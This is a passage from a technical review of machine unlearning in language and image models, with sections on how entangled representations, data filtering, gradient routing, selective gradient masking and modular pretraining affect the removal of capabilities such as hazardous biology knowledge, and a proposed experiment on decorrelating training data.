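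### Six models trained on the same data

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues tested whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They chose biology, about 3.7% of the tokens, as the knowledge to remove. They treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent topics and everything else as knowledge to retain.

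They varied entanglement with selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small group of parameters. They trained one model without it and the others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Biology separated further from the other topics on all three cloud scores as this share grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without telling the methods how it had been trained:

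- Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's error on biology, especially on words it predicts confidently, while training it on retained text.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection steers the activity for biology text towards random directions at one layer and holds the activity for retained text in place.

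Forgetting more of one capability usually does more damage to others, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting constant. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | Retain cost in the least entangled models | Cost on adjacent topics |
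|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

Each comparison is with the normally trained model. The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularisation, the models' error ranges overlap. For representation misdirection, the ratio is large, but the costs are only about a hundredth of those for weight divergence regularisation, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled models.

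This is the best evidence so far that entanglement raises the retain cost, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But gradient masking also concentrates biology knowledge in fewer parameters, and that alone might reduce the damage from unlearning, even if the knowledge's representations overlap with others just as much. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed other properties of the models.

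The six models are also a limited test of whether the relationship is graded, because with weighted gradient ascent they fell into two clusters, those with at most 40% masking and those with at least 60%. The scores are for only the last of 16 layers, while representation misdirection changes weights much earlier.

Biology appeared alongside other topics equally often in all six models' training data, yet the models differed in how entangled biology was with those topics. The training data alone therefore do not determine entanglement, and a forecast based on co-occurrence would hold only for a given way of training. Because co-occurrence did not vary, the experiment does not test whether it causes entanglement.

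### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied other factors. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) introduced the variance entanglement score and varied the composition of the data. Wybitul and colleagues classify this as indirect evidence, because more entangled examples may also be harder to unlearn for other reasons.

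A linear model shows why neighbours should suffer. Suppose it predicts w·x for an input x, and its prediction for an example f, which it should forget, is off by e. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error changes the weights by 2ηe f, where η is the step size. The prediction for any other input x then changes by

2ηe (f·x).

Inputs at right angles to f are unaffected, and the effect on other inputs grows with their overlap with f. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that damage is localised in this way for linear regression and derives a related result for logistic regression.

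Unlearning in language models also does more damage to knowledge that resembles what is removed. In *GONE* (2026), answer probability after unlearning was about 10 percentage points higher for the retained facts least similar to the forgotten ones than for the most similar. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports more damage to nearby examples, and its method counters this by training the model on them more often during unlearning.

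An average over all retained examples can hide this damage, as Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They divide the retained data into an adjacent set, which is strongly correlated with the examples to forget, and a remote set. For instance, if an image classifier has to forget one kind of object within a broader class, the adjacent set contains the other kinds in that class.

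Their method first unlearns the target while protecting only the remote set, then repairs the adjacent one. With a standard repair method, the model began to classify more of the forgotten examples correctly again, although its average loss on them stayed constant, because the loss fell on those most like the adjacent set and rose on the rest. Cheng and colleagues reduced this relapse by also penalising changes in how the loss was distributed across the forgotten examples. Entanglement can therefore cause problems both when unlearning the target damages its neighbours and when repairing them brings the target back.

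Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, study models that generate images from text. They define κ as the fraction of a concept's region of activity that other concepts also occupy. If an erased concept may still appear with probability at most ε, their theorem states that the activity for other concepts must move by an average of at least

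κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L limits how quickly the content of an image can change with the activity. The reason is that erasure has to move every point in the concept's region, including the points it shares.

Of the thirteen unlearning methods compared, none both erased its target thoroughly and preserved related concepts. With the most thorough method, the score for preserving neighbours was 32 out of 100 after erasing "castle" (κ = 0.27), but only 2 after erasing "dog" (κ = 0.89). The two concepts also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to κ alone, and the theorem bounds how far activity moves, not how much worse the images become.

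Das and Roy found that the directions for hazardous and general capabilities partly overlap in language models. To limit damage to general abilities, their method changes only the hazardous capability's directions that lie at right angles to those for general abilities. In Qwen3-8B, it cut average accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Ordinary gradient ascent kept 87.4% at a similar level of forgetting. The method also edits only selected parts of the network, so avoiding shared directions may not explain the whole difference.

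### Forecasts made before unlearning

A forecast can also predict the damage directly from the data, without estimating entanglement. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics and had two language models unlearn each set separately with three methods. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 5.2 on the target passages, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. In a follow-up test, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

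Su and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to predict the damage relative to the amount of forgetting. These models used 80 features, such as text length. The strongest single predictor was the distance between two sets of passages in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. On topics not used for fitting, the best statistical model in each setting explained 53% to 87% of the variance. Agreement was much weaker in a control experiment on Llama, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.59, so it is unclear how accurate such forecasts are.

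In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) built one network linking names that appear in the same chapters of the Harry Potter books and another linking names that appear together in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They calculated a prompt's entanglement score by adding up the names it contains, giving more weight to those closer to the central figures. Before unlearning, four language models recalled more facts when the score was higher, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

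When unlearning trained the models to give generic answers, the correlation remained positive (0.16 to 0.33), so well-connected facts were more likely to leak. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other outputs, made the correlation negative (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the set to be forgotten, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly.

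To test for causation, the study reworded prompts to change their scores, mostly by adding or removing names. But an extra name is also an extra hint, so this doesn't isolate the effect of entanglement. After gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts chosen for this test had a recall of 0.37 before rewording, and the low-scoring ones had 0.13. This conflicts with the study's account, since a negative correlation implies the opposite. The study also measures how much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten survives, not how much removing it damages the knowledge meant to be kept.

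Frequency complicates any forecast based on co-occurrence, because common topics occur together more often by chance. Frequency also affects forgetting directly. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. After unlearning, the models could answer few questions about either group, but their accuracy at completing the biographies was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. If frequent knowledge needs stronger unlearning, removing it could damage other capabilities more, even if it is no more entangled with them.

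Similarity is the hardest factor to separate from co-occurrence. Two programming languages may be very similar but rarely appear in the same document, while a recipe and the story of a family holiday often share a page but have little in common. Removing one capability from a pair should harm the other more for the recipe and the story if co-occurrence predicts the damage, and more for the programming languages if similarity does. The experiments on neighbouring knowledge mostly measured similarity, so they cannot show whether adding co-occurrence would improve the prediction.

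## Changing training data so that capabilities separate

If the training data affect which capabilities share units, engineers might be able to separate two capabilities by changing the data. According to the energy theorem, this takes very little change, but real networks probably need more.

### Supplying the missing combination

In the earlier chemistry example, 10% of documents use general chemistry, 2% also use a narrow laboratory skill, and none use the narrow skill alone. A mixed unit that encodes the broad skill minus the narrow one therefore saves energy.

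Repeating some of these documents and dropping others can shrink that saving but not reverse it, as long as each skill still appears in fewer than half the documents.

Now suppose engineers replace some of the documents that use neither skill with documents that use only the narrow one, until these make up 0.1% of the data. The mixed unit's activity would be −1 in the new documents, so it needs a constant of 1 to stay nonnegative. That constant makes it active in almost every document, including the 89.9% that use neither skill. The two sides of the inequality become

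left: (−1.079)² − 2 × 0.0179 = 1.128,

right: 0.1² + 0.021² = 0.010.

The mixed unit now uses 1.12 more energy than separate units. Because all four corners are filled, every other mixture is also worse than separate units. Engineers who follow the range rule should therefore add missing combinations, even if only a few, before they reweight the common ones.

Nonlinear units need many more of the new documents, because a ReLU unit can output zero on them without the constant. Under the earlier rule for rare features, mixing saves energy when P(broad | narrow) + P(narrow | broad) is above 1. Reweighting fails here too, because P(broad | narrow) stays at 1 until some documents contain the narrow skill without the broad one. The table shows the effect of adding such documents while keeping the number with general chemistry fixed.

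| Documents with the narrow skill alone | Extra energy of the mixed unit | Best linear code | Sum of the two probabilities | Best nonlinear code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | Mixed | 1.20 | Mixed |
| 0.1% | 1.12 | Modular | 1.15 | Mixed |
| 0.5% | 1.11 | Modular | 1.00 | Tie |
| 1% | 1.10 | Modular | 0.87 | Modular |

### Why the new documents might not help

A network that can make errors may ignore rare documents, as in the earlier example with one rare corner. Here it could treat the new documents as if they used both skills, which would be a mistake on one document in a thousand. Training might not penalise a language model even for this mistake if its predictions were just as good.

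Adding documents also gives the model more practice at the narrow skill, which is a problem if engineers want to remove that skill. Krishnan and colleagues found that knowledge that appeared more often in training was harder to unlearn, both with their invented biographies and in OLMo-7B, a model trained on real text. Reaching the 0.5% threshold in the table would increase the number of documents with the narrow skill by a quarter. Engineers could avoid this by replacing documents that use both skills instead of adding new ones.

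Some combinations of skills cannot exist because one skill requires the other. Nobody can plan a chemical synthesis without using chemistry, and even a bare list of steps relies on chemical terms. Engineers can, however, break accidental associations, such as a shared writing style. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied specialist fields such as nuclear physics. They included general scientific papers in the rest of their training data so that their measurements would reflect knowledge of the field rather than the format of a paper. The general papers also supply a missing combination, the format without the specialist knowledge.

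The number of combinations is another obstacle, since twenty skills that can each be present or absent combine in more than a million ways. Roth and colleagues asked only for every combination of each pair of variables, partly because no realistic dataset could contain every joint combination. That is more practical, but the earlier example with three sources shows that filling the corners for every pair does not guarantee modular units.

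### Repairing codes learned from correlated images

Image models provide the most controlled evidence on learning from correlated data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, most of them on images in which they had correlated two factors. In one dataset, the factors were an object's size and the viewing angle. A parameter σ set how far the two could differ, and a lower σ meant a stronger correlation. For each σ, the table gives a score for how hard it was to separate the two factors in the models' hidden variables. The middle column follows from the formula they used to sample the images.

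| σ | How much rarer opposite extremes were than matching values | Entanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 270,000 times | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | About 23 times | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | About 3 times | 0.13 |
| No correlation | Equally common | 0.08 |

The median score for the uncorrelated pairs of factors was 0.08 or 0.09 throughout. At σ = 0.2 the corners were almost empty, so the high score fits the range rule. At σ = 0.4 opposite extremes were fairly common, but the score was still three times as high as without correlation, so filling the corners was not enough to remove the effect of correlation in these models.

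The models were VAEs, which can mix correlated factors for a reason that is not part of the energy account. A standard VAE assumes that its hidden variables are independent. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with this assumption can exactly match the distribution of data with correlated factors only if its hidden variables mix those factors.

They then tried two repairs without supplying the missing combinations. The first used labelled images after training to fit a linear regression that recovered the two factors from the two mixed variables. With only 100 labels, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. The models had kept the factors separable even though individual variables mixed them, as the subspace account would predict. This repair worked less well when the correlation involved more than two hidden variables or when a factor, such as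 colour, had no natural order.

For the second repair, Träuble and colleagues trained new models on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They chose pairs that preserved the correlation. If only the object's size changed, for example, both sizes were typical for that viewing angle. The models still separated the factors much better, often perfectly. Showing a model that one factor can change while the others stay fixed may therefore be an alternative to supplying extreme combinations. For text, this might mean using pairs of documents that differ in only one skill, but these experiments used only images.

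Roth and colleagues' penalty also leaves the data unchanged. It improved classification by up to 28% when the correlations changed between training and testing. These results show that correlated sources can be separated, but none of the experiments removed a capability afterwards.

### Filtering the data

Engineers can also leave the correlation unchanged and remove the unwanted skill's data before training. In the chemistry example, removing every document with the narrow skill would also remove a fifth of the documents on general chemistry.

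Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces this loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge and found that filtering individual tokens suppressed it as effectively as filtering whole documents, with less harm to other capabilities. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, and in the largest models it slowed learning in the medical domain 7,000-fold, measured in training compute.

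Filtering depends on correctly identifying the text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces only a model without the skill, so a developer who wants to offer the skill to trusted users has to train a second model.

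### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the data and controls which part of the network learns from each example. During ordinary training, a backward pass calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing the weight would affect the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. If a unit has activity a and its mask m is 0 or 1, it passes on

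m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks gradients. The result is always a, so the network's output does not change. But when m is 0, the example cannot train earlier weights through that unit.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could also reproduce 5 to 9, so features learned from one group can also represent the other. With routing and a sparsity penalty, one half of the code learned 0 to 4 and the other half learned 5 to 9. A separate decoder that received only the second half produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

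To remove a capability from a language model, they used three steps:

1. Expand: add new units to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch, but on selected tokens in the target text, reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then briefly train on the text to keep to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mentioned forests or trees as the target. When they labelled all the target stories, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When they labelled only some, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to how much data they routed.

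The damage was larger in a 700-million-parameter model, where they routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the chosen units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially did more harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep. After some training on general text and retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. The virology knowledge was partly localised, but removing it cleanly required further training.

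### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to reduce this damage. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for the target knowledge, and they sort the training examples into three groups.

| Examples | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Uses the whole network | Only the reserved ones |
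| Labelled as knowledge to keep | Reserved parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | All |

The method masks the gradients of the reserved parameters, then permanently sets those parameters to zero after training. Cloud and colleagues instead masked the gradients of the activities. Masking an activity's gradient also changes the gradients of earlier layers, and it still lets target examples train some of the masked units' outgoing weights.

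The main test used the Wikipedia data described in the previous section, with biology as the target. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given loss on the other topics, the model trained with masking had a higher loss on biology than the models trained with either filter. Its final loss on the three related subjects was between those of the two filtered models. On general topics, it performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

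They also measured how much biology text each model needed to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Representation misdirection, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Some of the apparent resistance may have come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained weak-filter model with the same loss on other topics, the two relearned biology at the same rate.

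Gradient masking suits a narrow skill that depends on a broad one. Examples of the narrow skill can use the whole network in the forward pass but update only the reserved parameters, so those parameters mainly need to learn what the rest of the network does not already supply. The training data does not need documents that use the narrow skill alone. But if a document uses both skills and its label sends all its gradients to the reserved parameters, the rest of the network learns nothing from it about the broad skill, such as general chemistry.

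### How unlabelled examples end up in the right place

Both methods can remove knowledge that came partly from unlabelled examples, which filtering cannot do. The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then help to predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves a smaller error, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

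Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled data had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. They also checked the gradients directly and found that unlabelled Spanish text produced stronger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others.

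Absorption can also capture knowledge that should stay. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate then included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. Deleting the coordinate might therefore damage knowledge of other states. Wybitul and colleagues saw a possible case of this in their masked Wikipedia models. Medicine, chemistry and earth science moved away from unrelated topics, although the training treated all of them as knowledge to keep. They suspect unlabelled biology in those articles was the cause.

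### One model with several removable skills

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several capabilities at once. Every feed-forward layer has a large core, which is always active, and a small module for each specialist field. A batch of virology text, for example, activates the core and the virology module. The batch always trains the module but only sometimes trains the core. On general text, the core sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so that it learns to work with or without a module. To remove a skill, the developer switches off its module.

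One test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. About 1% of the training text came from these fields. With a fifth of the training compute, the model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, on both the skills to keep and those to remove. It used at most 10% more active parameters in its feed-forward layers.

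Modules outperformed filtering most clearly when only half the data had labels. Roland and colleagues measured the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. For the removed fields, where a lower share means better removal, the average was 60% with modules and 85% with filtering. When all the data had labels, modules gave results close to filtering at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters the score for retained virology was unusually high.

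Overlapping skills remain a problem for these methods. Roland and colleagues write that clean separation may be impossible when the skills overlap substantially. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another, and claim only that routing may offer a better trade-off. They also point out that a model could work out some of the dangerous knowledge from general biology, even without specialist documents.

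### The experiment nobody has done

No published work appears to have decorrelated a language model's pretraining data and then measured whether removing a capability did less damage.

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) made the nearest attempt in *Behemoth*. They trained 31-million-parameter transformers from scratch on invented facts, each made up of a subject, a relationship and an object. All the facts in one dataset were independent, while in another, a subject's value for one relationship completely determined its value for a second. They then edited the models, partly to see whether changing one fact would also change the linked one. They found it hard to make a model forget an entire relationship without severely damaging the rest.

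Their datasets do not isolate the effect of missing combinations. The linked relationships had two possible values, while those in the basic dataset had 400. Also, none of the datasets had two strongly correlated relationships and still included every combination.

A direct test would be to train the same small language model on several datasets that have the same amount of text and in which each skill appears as often in one dataset as in another. The two skills must be able to occur separately, as writing in an invented language and doing arithmetic can. The table gives a possible design, with the broad skill in 10% of documents and the narrow one in 2%.

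| Dataset | Both skills | Narrow alone | Broad alone | Neither | Linear prediction | Nonlinear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 2% | 0% | 8% | 90% | Mixed | Mixed |
| Rare exceptions | 1.9% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 89.9% | Modular | Mixed |
| Common exceptions | 1% | 1% | 9% | 89% | Modular | Modular |
| Independent | 0.2% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 88.2% | Modular | Modular |

The researchers would then remove the narrow skill from every model with the same method, stop at the same amount of forgetting, and measure the damage to the broad skill. They would use the same test documents for every model and repeat the training with several random seeds. If range determines the outcome, most of the reduction in damage should come between the first and second datasets. If the nonlinear rule is right, most of it should come between the second and third. If the damage depends mainly on how similar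 the skills are, it should hardly change across datasets.

Measuring the models before removal would help explain the result. The researchers could check individual units, which both predictions concern, and score how much the two skills' directions overlap. They could also measure how the examples interact during training. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives conditions under which forgetting is harmful when "coherence" between the examples to keep and those to forget is high, but can avoid harming the rest when it is low. If the new documents reduced the damage without changing units, directions or coherence, neither version of the energy account would explain the reduction.

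Training one more model on the nested dataset with selective gradient masking would make a null result easier to interpret. If the same removal method did less damage in that model, but changing the data made no difference, this would suggest that the skills can be separated, but not by supplying the missing combinations.
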